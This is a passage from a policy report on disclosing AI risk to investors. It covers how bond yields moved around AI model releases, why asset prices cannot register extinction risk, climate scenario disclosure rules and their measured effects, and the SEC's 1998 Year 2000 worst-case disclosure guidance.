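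Chance is a serious concern because bond yields move for many reasons. Between 6 and 16 November 2026, for example, the 10-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92%, nearly three times a move of 0.1 points, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran two main tests. The first replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often yields moved as much as they had around the real dates. The second kept the release dates and shifted the history of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's, but it could use only releases up to 7 July 2025.

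The table gives the probability of seeing such large movements if the releases had no effect. The probabilities are adjusted because the economists tested many bonds at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days before and after | 30 trading days before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved closer | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
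| Forecast moved closer | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved further away | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved further away | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

By the usual 0.05 standard, the evidence is fairly strong that yields fell in the weeks around releases that brought the forecast date closer. The evidence that they stayed down for six weeks is weaker. The pattern did not depend on any single release, such as the one four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. When Andrews and Farboodi dropped two or three release dates, they still found a fall in yields, but for some combinations it was no longer statistically significant. For the longest bonds, the result also held after Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic news and stock market volatility. Thirty releases in three years are still a small sample, and more than half of them came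 in 2025.

### Why yields may have fallen

Yields fell when AI progress sped up, although Chow and colleagues expected investors to push them up. In the simplest model, which treats the whole economy as one average person, a fall means that people expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. To explain the fall, each release would have had to lower expected yearly growth by about 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 or 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi found these figures surprisingly large and considered other explanations.

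AI may make shareholders richer and workers poorer. If the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to lose income, they will save more, and yields can fall while the economy grows. Alternatively, most of the gains may go to wealthy households, which save much of what they earn and put some of it in bonds, which can also lower yields. Both explanations are compatible with faster growth, but only the first implies that AI will make many people worse off.

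Investors might also think that AI will increase tax revenue and so make US government debt safer. There is little evidence for this, because the cost of insuring against a US default changed little around the releases. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* still lists better government finances and precautionary saving among the reasons AI might lower rates in the medium term. PIMCO manages bond funds, which gain when rates fall.

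None of these accounts explains why yields did not rise around the releases that moved the forecast date further away. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that even those releases were good news by other measures. The Metaculus forecast of the chance of human-level AI before 2040 still rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 points around the releases that brought the date closer.

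Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) builds on an earlier version of the study. Andrews and Farboodi report that it found yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developer can run or rent out, but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rise fits the explanation based on inequality if open models spread the gains from AI more widely, because workers would then have less reason to save. But open models are also harder to control, and a greater fear of extinction would raise yields too. These two interpretations have opposite implications for welfare, and yields alone are not enough to tell them apart. The difference between open and closed models may also not be very robust, since Andrews and Farboodi got similar results when they added releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight,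 to their own analysis.

Share prices are also ambiguous. High prices for AI shares may reflect optimism, but fear could also raise them, according to a model in Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). If AI displaces workers, AI companies may do well just as many households lose their income. AI shares would then work like insurance, paying out when people most need money.

Suppose that an AI share will be worth $200 if mass displacement happens, which has a 10% chance, and $50 otherwise. On average it will be worth $65. But if an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people after displacement, they should value the share as highly as a certain payment of about $96:

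(0.1 × 4 × $200 + 0.9 × $50) ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) ≈ $96

Disclosing displacement risk could raise the share price of the AI company that creates the risk. An observer who ignored this would conclude that investors were much more hopeful than they are. Fear of displacement would also make people want safe bonds, so yields would fall, as they did around the model releases. But if the releases increased that fear, AI shares should have risen too, and Andrews and Farboodi found no reliable movement in the shares of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, or in the broader US market.

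### Why extinction has no price of its own

An asset's price is the expected value of its future payments, each weighted by how much people will want the money. Nobody will want money after human extinction, so any payment due then has zero weight, whatever the asset.

A government bond that pays out in 20 years might sell for $60 today, and a claim on an AI developer's profits in the same year for $30. If investors come to believe there is a 10% chance of human extinction before then, the bond falls to $54 and the claim to $27, so the bond still costs twice as much. Andrews and Farboodi prove that whenever two assets pay on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives.

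Around model releases, ordinary US government bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked bonds of the same maturity, at least for maturities of nine years or more. A change in extinction risk alone could not have caused this, so investors must also have changed their minds about something else, perhaps inflation.

A developer's share price is a poor measure of extinction risk, even when the developer discloses that risk. Suppose a developer publishes evidence that its next model could cause human extinction. Investors convinced by the evidence would have no financial reason to swap that developer's shares for those of an unrelated company, because both would be worthless afterwards. The developer's share price might still fall because investors expect new regulation or lawsuits in the years before any disaster, but that fall would not measure the danger itself. The same limitation will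 apply to Anthropic's share price.

Extinction risk affects how much money in 20 years is worth today, so interest rates are the only place to look for it, but growth, inflation and government debt affect them too. Investors also cannot easily correct a market that ignores the danger. Someone who expects extinction in 2045 can bet now that rates will rise, but the bet pays only if other investors come to share the fear while she still has time to spend the winnings. She could also borrow money and spend it now, but only as much as banks will lend her.

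### Catastrophes that people survive

The prospect of a catastrophe that leaves most people alive, by contrast, lowers yields on safe bonds. Some assets will still pay out afterwards, when people need the money more, so people will pay extra for safe bonds in advance.

The risks of extinction and of survivable catastrophe can offset each other's effects on interest rates. In the earlier example, a 2% chance of extinction raised the one-year real rate from 3% to about 5%. Suppose there is also a 2% chance of an AI disaster that halves everyone's spending. On its own, that risk would lower the rate to about 1%, because an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to the survivors. Together, the two risks leave the rate at 3%, so investors can seriously fear both even when interest rates look normal.

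Survivable catastrophes also affect some companies more than others, and share prices can reflect this. Chow and colleagues mention a study of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, which found that shares did worse if the company was based in a city that Soviet missiles were more likely to hit. Investors must have thought it possible that some cities would be destroyed while the stock market survived. The sudden loss of an AI model that only some companies depend on is the same kind of risk.

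Companies can also insure against such losses, but the insurance only helps if the insurer survives to pay. An insurance premium would measure risk more precisely than a share price, because it applies to one company, a defined event and usually a single year. But insurers may refuse to cover an AI risk even if the average loss is small.

An insurer might cover 1,000 companies, each with a 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million in an AI accident. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will very rarely face more than 20. If all 1,000 companies run on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average yearly cost is still $100 million, but there is a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in claims. Few insurers would hold that much in reserve for one kind of policy.

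An insurer may exclude AI losses because it fears that many claims will arrive together or because it lacks the data to set a price, so the exclusion doesn't show that it thinks an accident is likely. If companies disclosed which models they depend on, insurers would have more data for pricing and could limit how many customers they cover for the same failure. No insurer can cover extinction, and a disaster large enough to bankrupt insurers is nearly as uninsurable.

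### Do investors give AI risk too little weight?

Showing that investors underweight a risk requires knowing how much weight it deserves. For AI, there are only forecasts, which differ by decades on when AGI will arrive. If the experts who expect it around 2050 are right, a 10-year real yield below 3% is not a mistake. But if AGI arrives before 2030 and transforms the economy within a few years, investors are badly underestimating it.

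In early 2023, Chow and colleagues suggested betting that real interest rates would rise. The 30-year real rate has roughly doubled since then, so anyone who made that bet probably made money. But the rise had several causes, so the gain does not prove that investors had neglected AI in 2022.

In the study of model releases, investors appear to have traded government bonds in response to news about AI, which suggests they don't ignore it altogether. The study doesn't show that they reacted by the right amount or that they were thinking about disasters. To find out whether they react too slowly, researchers would have to check whether AI forecasts predict bond returns over the following years, and three years of releases is too little data for that.

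Even if prices were perfectly accurate, companies might still spend too little on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction and concluded that society invests far too little in AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions. That conclusion concerns the value of human lives, and share prices leave out most of that value. Scenario-based disclosure could still change how investors value one company relative to another, but only when the scenarios involve losses that some companies would survive.

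## Climate risk: scenario disclosure and its measured effects

Companies have published climate scenarios for almost ten years, so there is a record of what this kind of disclosure does. The practice grew out of Carney's 2015 proposal for a voluntary standard. Later that year, the Financial Stability Board set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), chaired by Michael Bloomberg, to write one.

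### The Task Force's recommendations

In June 2017 the Task Force recommended 11 disclosures under four headings.

| Heading | What a company should describe |
|---|---|
| Governance | How the board oversees climate risks, and what managers do about them |
| Strategy | The risks and opportunities over the short, medium and long term, their effect on the business and its financial plans, and how resilient its strategy is in different scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less |
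| Risk management | How it identifies, assesses and manages climate risks, and how this fits into its general risk management |
| Metrics and targets | The measures it uses, its greenhouse gas emissions, and its targets |

The disclosure on resilience was the most unusual. A company has to suppose, for example, that governments introduce a high carbon price, and then explain whether its strategy would still work. The Task Force distinguished physical risk, such as damage from floods, from transition risk, meaning possible losses as laws, customers and technology move away from fossil fuels.

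The Task Force treated scenarios as hypothetical futures, not forecasts. It did not ask companies to assign them probabilities, although the legal test for materiality depends on probability.

Companies chose their own scenarios, apart from the one at 2°C or less, and could describe the results in words. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *The Tragedy on the Financial Horizon is Closer Than You Think* (2023), the Task Force at first encouraged companies simply to write narratives of different futures. Many later turned to complex economic models, often using scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors.

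### IFRS S2

In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board, a sister body of the board that writes international accounting standards, turned the recommendations into a standard, IFRS S2. The Task Force disbanded a few months later. IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it.

On governance, a company must name the board committee or person responsible for climate risks. It must also explain how often they receive information, how the company makes sure they have the right skills, and how they weigh climate risks in major decisions. On resilience, it must use scenario analysis and disclose:

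- what the analysis implies for its strategy and business model, and how it would respond
- the main uncertainties
- its capacity to adapt, for example by using spare funds or converting existing assets
- which scenarios it used, where they came from, what they assume, how far ahead they look, and whether one of them matches the latest international climate agreement

The company chooses its own scenarios and its own definition of "long term". Its method must suit its exposure to climate risk and its skills and resources. It must reassess its resilience every year, but it need not repeat the scenario analysis until it revises its strategy, perhaps every three to five years.

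IFRS S2 requires companies to disclose the expected financial effects of climate change in figures. A company may leave the figures out if it can't separate these effects from others, if the estimates would be too uncertain to be useful, or if it lacks the skills or resources to produce them. It must then explain why and describe the effects in words. If an AI disclosure law copied these exceptions, almost any company could claim that its estimates were too uncertain.

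Some lawmakers have limited companies' choice of scenarios. Australian law requires at least two, one with warming of 1.5°C and one with warming well above 2°C. The European Union's (EU) detailed standards, adopted in 2023, require companies to consider a high-emissions scenario when they assess physical risk and a 1.5°C scenario when they assess transition risk. Australia also protects companies from private lawsuits over their scenario analysis for the first three years, although the regulator can still take them to court. This protection gives lawyers less reason to prefer a list of warnings to a scenario with numbers.

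### Unilever's two futures

The consumer goods company Unilever was an early adopter of scenario disclosure. In its 2017 annual report, it assessed how warming of 2°C or 4°C by 2100 would affect its business in 2030, 13 years ahead and much further than most analysts' forecasts. It assumed that its activities would stay the same as in 2017 and that it would take no action to protect itself.

In Unilever's 2°C scenario, governments quickly price carbon dioxide at $75 to $100 a tonne and restrict deforestation, which raises the cost of ingredients and packaging. Unilever assumed no significant physical damage by 2030. In the 4°C scenario, governments do less, so Unilever left out the cost of regulation and looked only at physical effects. Water shortages reduce harvests, storms and floods disrupt factories and deliveries, and a weaker economy lowers sales.

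Unilever concluded that both scenarios posed financial risks by 2030, mainly because its supplies would cost more. The effects on sales and on its own factories would be fairly small, and it would not have to change its business model materially.

The disclosure is useful because it shows that Unilever's main exposure was through the farms and factories that supply it. But Unilever gave no total loss that an analyst could put into a forecast. An analyst could use the carbon price for only a rough calculation. If a hypothetical food company's suppliers emitted 10 million tonnes a year and passed on the whole cost, the company would pay an extra $750 million to $1 billion a year.

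Unilever also assessed separately some risks that could occur together. Severe floods might lead a government to introduce a high carbon price, and a company would then face both costs in the same year. An AI disclosure could have the same gap if a company considered the sudden loss of its AI supplier in one scenario and emergency regulation in another, since a single accident could cause both.

The Sabin Center's article reports that Climate Action 100+, an investor group, scored the most carbon-intensive listed companies on their climate commitments. Most had made progress on publishing net-zero emissions targets, usually for 2050, but almost none had changed their plans for investing in new plants and equipment to match. Companies usually plan that spending three to five years ahead, but the oil field or power station it pays for may operate for decades. If disclosure changed how boards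 allocate money, the change should appear in these investment plans.

### The rules in late 2026

By late 2025, more than 35 jurisdictions outside the United States had adopted the International Sustainability Standards Board's standards, which include IFRS S2 on climate, or were preparing to. Australia began applying its version of IFRS S2 to its largest companies in 2025, and Japan will require the largest companies on the Tokyo exchange to follow an equivalent standard from the financial year ending in March 2027. Since April 2022, British law has required many large companies to analyse their resilience in different climate scenarios, though it lets them choose the scenarios.

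The EU has kept its requirements but applies them to far fewer companies. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive was originally meant to cover about 50,000 companies. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly turnover, which excludes most of the original group. In the same month, EFRAG, the body that drafts the detailed standards, proposed removing 61% of the compulsory data points.

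In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate rule in March 2024 but no longer supports it. The rule required a company to describe its climate scenarios only if it already used them and had found that climate risk was likely to have a material effect on it. This gave companies a reason not to run scenarios, since a company that had never run one had none to disclose.

The SEC's climate disclosure rule never took effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, and stopped defending it in March 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* reported that the agency then asked the court to decide the case, although it would neither defend nor reconsider the rule. The court refused and paused the case in September 2025. On 21 May 2026, it denied the opponents' request to resume the case, according to the Climate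 Litigation Database.

Eight days later the SEC proposed to withdraw the whole rule. Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026) reports more than 19,000 public comments, mostly form letters. At the end of August the SEC told the court that it was still reviewing them. Until it finishes, companies must follow guidance from 2010 on how existing rules apply to climate change. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) points out that withdrawal should change little in practice, because companies never had to comply.

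The SEC's reasons matter more for AI than the withdrawal itself. In its fact sheet on the proposal, the agency argued that it never had the legal power to make the rule, and that the rule conflicts with an approach in which each company discloses what is material to it. Dewey (2026) explains in *SEC Climate Rescission* that the SEC now reads its powers narrowly, so that any disclosure it requires must resemble the items Congress listed in the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Those lists do not mention AI either. On that reading, the SEC could not require companies to disclose AI scenarios without a new law.

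The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which sued over the rule, objected to prediction itself, arguing in *NCLA Tells SEC* (2026) that companies would have to guess what regulations the government might impose, how consumers would respond and how courts would rule. Supporters of the rule replied that these uncertainties affect profits whether or not companies disclose them. Common Dreams' *SEC Urged to End Trump Push to Eliminate Climate Disclosure Rules* quoted Janet Ranganathan of the World Resources Institute as saying that withdrawing the rule would not remove the risk but would blindfold investors to it.

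### California and compelled speech

California made the closest American attempt at compulsory scenario disclosure. In October 2023 it passed two laws for large companies that do business in the state. SB 253 requires those with yearly revenue above $1 billion to publish their emissions. SB 261 requires those with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks, based on the Task Force's framework, according to the National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026). A court estimated that SB 261 would cover about 2,675 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). State officials had earlier expected more than 4,100, The Independent's *Appeals court pauses California law requiring companies to report climate-related financial risk* reported.

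The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that California's climate disclosure laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. They called the required statements "ideological" and "judgment-laden", according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). California replied that the laws regulate commercial speech, which has weaker protection.

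The outcome of a compelled-speech case depends largely on whether the speech is commercial. A law that compels commercial speech must advance a substantial public interest without going much further than necessary. Laws that compel other speech usually have to pass strict scrutiny, and few do. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is narrowly tailored to it.

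The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended SB 261 in November 2025. On 9 November 2026, it ruled two to one on whether to block the laws while the lawsuit continues.

| What a company must publish | How the court classified it | Likely to be constitutional? |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) | Commercial speech | Yes |
| Emissions of its suppliers, customers and other third parties (Scope 3) | Noncommercial speech | No |
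| A report on its climate-related financial risks (SB 261) | Noncommercial speech | No |

The Ninth Circuit majority accepted Scope 1 and 2 reporting because it covers facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment. The majority compared this reporting to product warnings, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Scope 3 reporting failed partly because a company must get the data from others or estimate it, and partly because the judges thought the data was too remote from investors' decisions.

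SB 261 failed because it calls for predictions and value judgments, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). A company would have to predict legislation, litigation and reputational damage, and then assess how climate change should influence its business model. The judges considered this a subjective opinion on a politically contested topic. They also held that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly.

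The evidence weighs against the court's suggestion of voluntary disclosure. Companies had followed the Task Force's voluntary framework for years, but Armour and colleagues concluded that it had not given investors what they need to price climate risk. They also noted that managers may prefer not to disclose a risk that the market underprices, because disclosure would lower the share price. The court's other suggestion, direct regulation, is stronger where the aim is to prevent external harm.

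The ruling is preliminary, and a trial could end differently. The dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked SB 253 entirely. The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports his view that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. Either side had until 23 November to ask for a rehearing, and the case may reach the Supreme Court.

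A California law requiring AI scenarios would probably face the same objection, because a frontier developer would have to predict lawsuits and new regulation, and the court treated such forecasts as opinion. Required facts about a developer's own conduct, such as its test results or number of safety incidents, would be more like the emissions figures that the court accepted. A federal rule for companies that sell shares to the public might also be easier to defend, because it would apply to documents that investors use when they buy, while SB 261 also covers companies that don't sell shares to the public.

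### How many companies disclose their resilience

The Task Force checked each year how far companies followed its recommendations. In its last status report, published in 2023, it used software to search the reports of more than 1,300 large companies. For the 2022 financial year, 58% disclosed at least five of the 11 recommended items, up from 18% two years earlier. Only 4% disclosed all 11. Only about one company in ten disclosed its resilience in different scenarios, the rarest item. The software could detect whether a company discussed a topic but could not judge the quality of the discussion.

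For *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and colleagues trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to sort paragraphs from corporate reports under the Task Force's four headings. They applied it to more than 800 companies that had endorsed the recommendations. The companies wrote mainly about governance and risk management, which commit them to little, and less about strategy and metrics, which investors need to estimate losses. The researchers concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk, meaning statements companies can make without binding themselves to anything, and called for mandatory disclosure.

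A larger study published in 2024 measured the proportion of climate commitments that were vague in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. The proportion was higher at companies that supported voluntary disclosure initiatives and lower at those that investors had targeted through Climate Action 100+. Emissions also grew faster at companies whose commitments were vaguer. These results suggest that pressure from particular investors works better than a general pledge, but they don't prove that joining an initiative makes a company vaguer, because companies under criticism may be more likely to join.

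### What emissions figures changed

The best evidence that climate disclosure changes conduct comes from rules on emissions. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues, 2021) examines a 2013 British rule that made listed companies publish their emissions in their annual reports. It compares these companies with others in Europe that had no such duty. The data come from the EU's emissions trading system, which recorded emissions at each large industrial site both before and after the rule.

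Emissions of the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the others. Their gross margins (the proportion of revenue left after direct production costs) did not change significantly, so the reductions probably cost little. The data from individual sites were already public, so the rule mostly required companies to add up their emissions and report the total in a document that directors approve and investors read. Making public information more prominent may therefore be enough to change what a company does.

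American studies found effects of similar size. Since 2010, the US government has required large industrial sites, generally those emitting at least 25,000 tonnes a year, to report their emissions. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that emissions fell by 7.9% after the government published the figures. He attributes much of the fall to managers being able to compare their sites' emissions with those of competitors.

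*The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that power plants covered by the same programme reduced their emissions per unit of electricity by 7%. But companies that also owned plants below the reporting threshold let emission rates rise at those plants, so the programme partly moved their pollution to plants that didn't have to report it. An AI rule that applied only to public products might likewise push risky work into internal systems.

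The Ninth Circuit relied on studies of this kind when it accepted California's emissions rule, citing reductions of about 7% to 8%. It had no comparable evidence that risk reports or Scope 3 figures reduce emissions.

### What investors did with the information

Large investors say they want climate disclosure. Ilhan, Krueger, Sautner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate Risk Disclosure and Institutional Investors*, surveyed more than 400 of them. About half considered it as important as financial reporting, and almost a third considered it more important. Investors may not act on what they say in a survey, so the researchers also used a 2015 French law that required institutional investors to report their own exposure to climate risk. After the law, companies in which French institutions held more shares improved their climate disclosure more than other companies did. This is good evidence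 that investor demand improves disclosure, but it doesn't show how disclosure affects prices.

Investor demand was more direct at Exxon, where about 62% of shareholder votes in May 2017 supported a proposal that the oil company report how policies to limit warming to 2°C would affect it. Exxon published a report the following February, using assumptions it had chosen itself, and concluded that its investments faced little risk.

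Several studies link disclosure to the value of shares or the cost of borrowing:

- **Share prices.** Matsumura, Prakash and Vera-Muñoz (2014), in *Firm-Value Effects of Carbon Emissions and Carbon Disclosures*, studied large US companies from 2006 to 2008. Each extra 1,000 tonnes of emissions went with a company value about $212,000 lower. For a company emitting 1 million tonnes, that is $212 million. Companies that disclosed their emissions were also worth more than similar companies that did not, though the healthiest companies may simply have been the most willing to disclose.
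- **Liquidity.** Krueger, Sautner, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Mandatory ESG Disclosure Around the World*, found that investors could trade shares more easily after countries made companies report on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The effect was strongest where a government body imposed the rule and companies could not opt out by explaining why. Greater liquidity tends to lower a company's cost of capital.
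- **Credit risk.** Kölbel, Leippold, Rillaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Ask BERT*, studied the price of insurance against a company's default. After the Paris climate agreement of 2015, this insurance cost more when a company's annual report said more about transition risk. It cost less when the report said more about physical risk.

The result on default insurance is the closest to a test of scenario disclosure because it concerns what companies write about future losses, but the study covered ordinary risk factors, which need not contain a scenario. A plausible explanation for the opposite effects is that text on transition risk revealed losses that lenders had not expected, while text on physical risk reassured them that the company understood its exposure. AI disclosures could raise or lower prices for the same reasons.

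None of these studies isolates the effect of disclosing scenarios. British and American emissions rules did not require scenarios, and ESG rules cover dozens of subjects. Rules based on the Task Force's framework usually introduce scenarios together with emissions figures and governance statements, so any of these could cause a later change in prices. The few companies that voluntarily disclosed scenarios early were unusual, so comparing them with the rest is unreliable.

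Australia offers a better opportunity to measure effects because it is phasing in its rules by company size in 2025, 2026 and 2027, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below each threshold. This would measure the combined effect of all the disclosure rules. To isolate the effect of scenario disclosure, a regulator would have to require it from some companies but not from similar ones that publish the same emissions data.

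The 7% to 8% reductions in emissions came from disclosing a number that managers can measure every year, compare with competitors and reduce. Managers can't do this with a description of how the company would fare in 2035, so the reductions don't support the case for AI scenarios. The closer AI equivalent of an emissions figure would be a regular count of safety incidents or the proportion of models tested before release.

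### Do standard scenarios understate the damage?

A scenario can also mislead investors if its assumptions are too mild. Economic models of climate change usually contain a damage function, a formula that converts warming into lost output. One of the best known is in the 2016 version of DICE, a model built by the Nobel Prize-winning economist William Nordhaus:

share of world output lost = 0.00236 × (warming in °C)²

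At 3°C the formula gives a loss of 2.1%, and at 6°C a loss of 8.5%. If the economy grows by 2% a year, the loss at 3°C equals about one year of growth. A company that used this formula would find that even extreme warming hardly affected its customers.

*The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (Trust, Joshi, Lenton and colleagues, 2023), a report by British actuaries and climate scientists, argued that such results are implausible. Many models leave out migration, war, the way one disaster can set off another, and tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly and perhaps irreversibly. Financial firms had published results from these models that made a much hotter world look almost harmless. The actuaries and scientists worried that readers would mistake the figures' precision for accuracy.

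Howard and Sterner (2017) had already found larger losses in *Few and Not So Far Between*, which combined earlier estimates and corrected for duplicated studies. They put the loss from 3°C of warming at 7% to 8% of output even without catastrophic effects, more than three times the DICE estimate.

In November 2024 the NGFS responded to the criticism by adopting a new damage function, which made losses in its scenarios several times larger. The function came from *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), in which Kotz, Levermann and Wenz estimated that past emissions alone would leave world income 19% lower by 2050 than it would otherwise be. Other economists then found that removing one country with faulty data, Uzbekistan, cut the estimated loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz and colleagues corrected their 2050 figure to 17%, with a wider range of uncertainty,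 and withdrew the paper in December 2025.

The episode shows how much a standard scenario can depend on a single paper. It doesn't show that the milder estimates were right, since a loss of 23% is still far above those in DICE. When thousands of companies use the same scenario, they all repeat any mistake in it, and their agreement can look like confirmation. Scenarios that companies choose for themselves avoid that problem but are hard to compare and easy to make flattering. Armour and colleagues favour standard scenarios together with raw data on each company's physical assets, which would at least let investors rerun the calculation with other assumptions.

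Defenders of the models also argue that scenarios are meant to explore the future, not predict it. That is a fair answer to someone who reads them as forecasts, but it is less convincing when a company uses a scenario to assure investors that its strategy is resilient, because the assurance is only as reliable as the scenario's assumptions about climate damage.

The Sabin Center's article also criticizes the standard scenarios for focusing on the wrong years. The scenarios work backwards from temperatures in 2100 and follow smooth paths that are not tied to particular laws. Companies can then dismiss the results as remote or assume that new technology will rescue them. The article recommends focusing on the next 10 to 15 years and on abrupt policy changes, such as the large American subsidies for clean energy in 2022. In 2025 the NGFS published its first short-term scenarios, which run to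 2030 and include sudden policy changes and natural disasters.

Nobody has an equivalent of the damage function for AI, even a disputed one. A regulator that wrote a standard AI scenario would have to choose the size of the accident largely by judgment, and a mild choice would make every company look safe. To avoid this problem for climate change, the actuaries and climate scientists proposed starting from ruin and working backwards to the conditions that would cause it. A company that depends on AI could do the same without estimating how likely an accident is. For example, it could ask how many days it could operate without its main model before it ran out of cash.

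## The Year 2000 computer problem: disclosing a worst case

In 1998, almost 20 years before the climate Task Force published its recommendations, the SEC told American companies to describe a worst case that none of them had experienced. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so on 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900. Anything that relied on dates, from payment systems to the chips in lifts, could then fail or give wrong results.

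President Clinton said that repairs would cost tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. A widely reported estimate by the research firm Gartner, which included disruption and lawsuits, was up to $1 trillion. In an industry survey, 44% of the companies that answered said the fault had already caused disruptions. But nobody knew what would happen when every system reached the date at once.

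### The SEC's 1998 release

The SEC rarely issues guidance on a single risk, but in July 1998 it published the *Statement of the Commission Regarding Disclosure of Year 2000 Issues and Consequences*, which explained how existing rules applied to the Year 2000 problem. The main rule concerns management's discussion and analysis, the section of a filing where executives explain the company's results and prospects. Under guidance from 1989, executives may leave out a known uncertainty if they conclude that it is not reasonably likely to happen. Otherwise they must assume it will happen and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely.

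For the Year 2000 problem, a company had to make a disclosure if either of these was true:

- It had not finished assessing the problem.
- The consequences would be material if the company ignored everything it was doing to prevent them.

The SEC described the second test as measuring the problem on a "gross" basis. Without clear evidence that it was ready, a company had to assume its systems would fail. It had to assume the same of important suppliers unless they had promised in writing to be ready.

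Suppose a retailer would lose $200 million if its systems failed, and expects its repairs to reduce the chance of failure to 1%. Multiplying the loss by its probability gives $2 million, which the retailer might call immaterial. On a gross basis, it has to consider the full $200 million. An AI rule could copy this test by requiring a developer to consider what would happen if its safeguards failed. The developer could not then avoid the subject by expressing confidence in its safeguards.

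The disclosure had four parts.

| Part | What a company had to describe |
|---|---|
| Readiness | Its progress in repairing and testing its computers and the chips in its equipment, when it expected to finish, and whether important suppliers and customers would be ready |
| Costs | Material past and expected spending on the problem |
| Risks | Its "most reasonably likely worst case" scenarios, including any material loss of revenue it could estimate |
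| Contingency plans | How it would cope with those scenarios, for example by changing suppliers or stockpiling raw materials |

The third part is awkwardly worded, because the worst case is rarely likely. A sensible reading is the worst outcome that a company could not reasonably dismiss. A company that did not know the answer had to say so and explain what it had done to find out. A company without a contingency plan had to disclose that, and say whether and when it would write one.

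The SEC suggested that companies describe their readiness to investors much as they would to their own boards, in plain language that answered questions such as "will we be ready?" It also pointed out that one company's disclosure could force others to make their own. If a telephone company warned that its service might fail, many of its customers would have to consider giving their own investors a similar warning. The same could happen if a major AI supplier disclosed that it might have to withdraw a model.

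### Protection from lawsuits

Several industries told the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 problem that companies were withholding information that would help others with repairs, because they feared being sued if it proved inaccurate. The committee reported that companies most often blamed litigation and the loss of competitive advantage for their "bare-bones disclosure". The SEC's existing requirements had not overcome this reluctance.

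Congress responded with the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998), which Clinton signed in October. The Act had two main protections, which applied to statements made up to July 2001:

- **Honest warnings.** If a company labelled a written statement as a Year 2000 readiness disclosure, someone suing the company generally could not use the statement to prove that its contents were true. A manufacturer could warn that its heating controls might fail, and a customer could not use that warning as proof of the fault.
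- **Honest mistakes.** A company was liable for a false statement only if the claimant could show that it was material and that the company had known it was false, intended to mislead or acted recklessly. The claimant needed "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than in most civil cases.

The Act also let competitors cooperate on repairs without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide markets or organise boycotts. Government agencies could collect information in confidence, and nobody could use that information in a civil lawsuit.

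But the Act did not protect statements in SEC filings from investor lawsuits under the securities laws, or stop regulators from suing companies. A company that described its worst case in an annual report therefore had to rely on the ordinary safe harbour. The Act gave more protection to companies that warned their customers, suppliers and competitors.

It also left customers free to sue over a faulty product, provided their claim did not rest only on the company's statements about it. An AI law with the same design could protect a developer that shares worrying test results, while leaving it liable for any accident.

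### What companies disclosed

SEC staff began issuing guidance on the problem in 1997. According to the SEC's *Supplement to Commissioner Unger's June 10, 1998, Testimony* (1998), 10% of annual reports filed in the first four months of 1997 contained the phrase "Year 2000", compared with 70% a year later. Most companies that filed in early 1997 therefore left out a risk less than three years away, well within the five years that analysts usually forecast, although some may have considered it immaterial.

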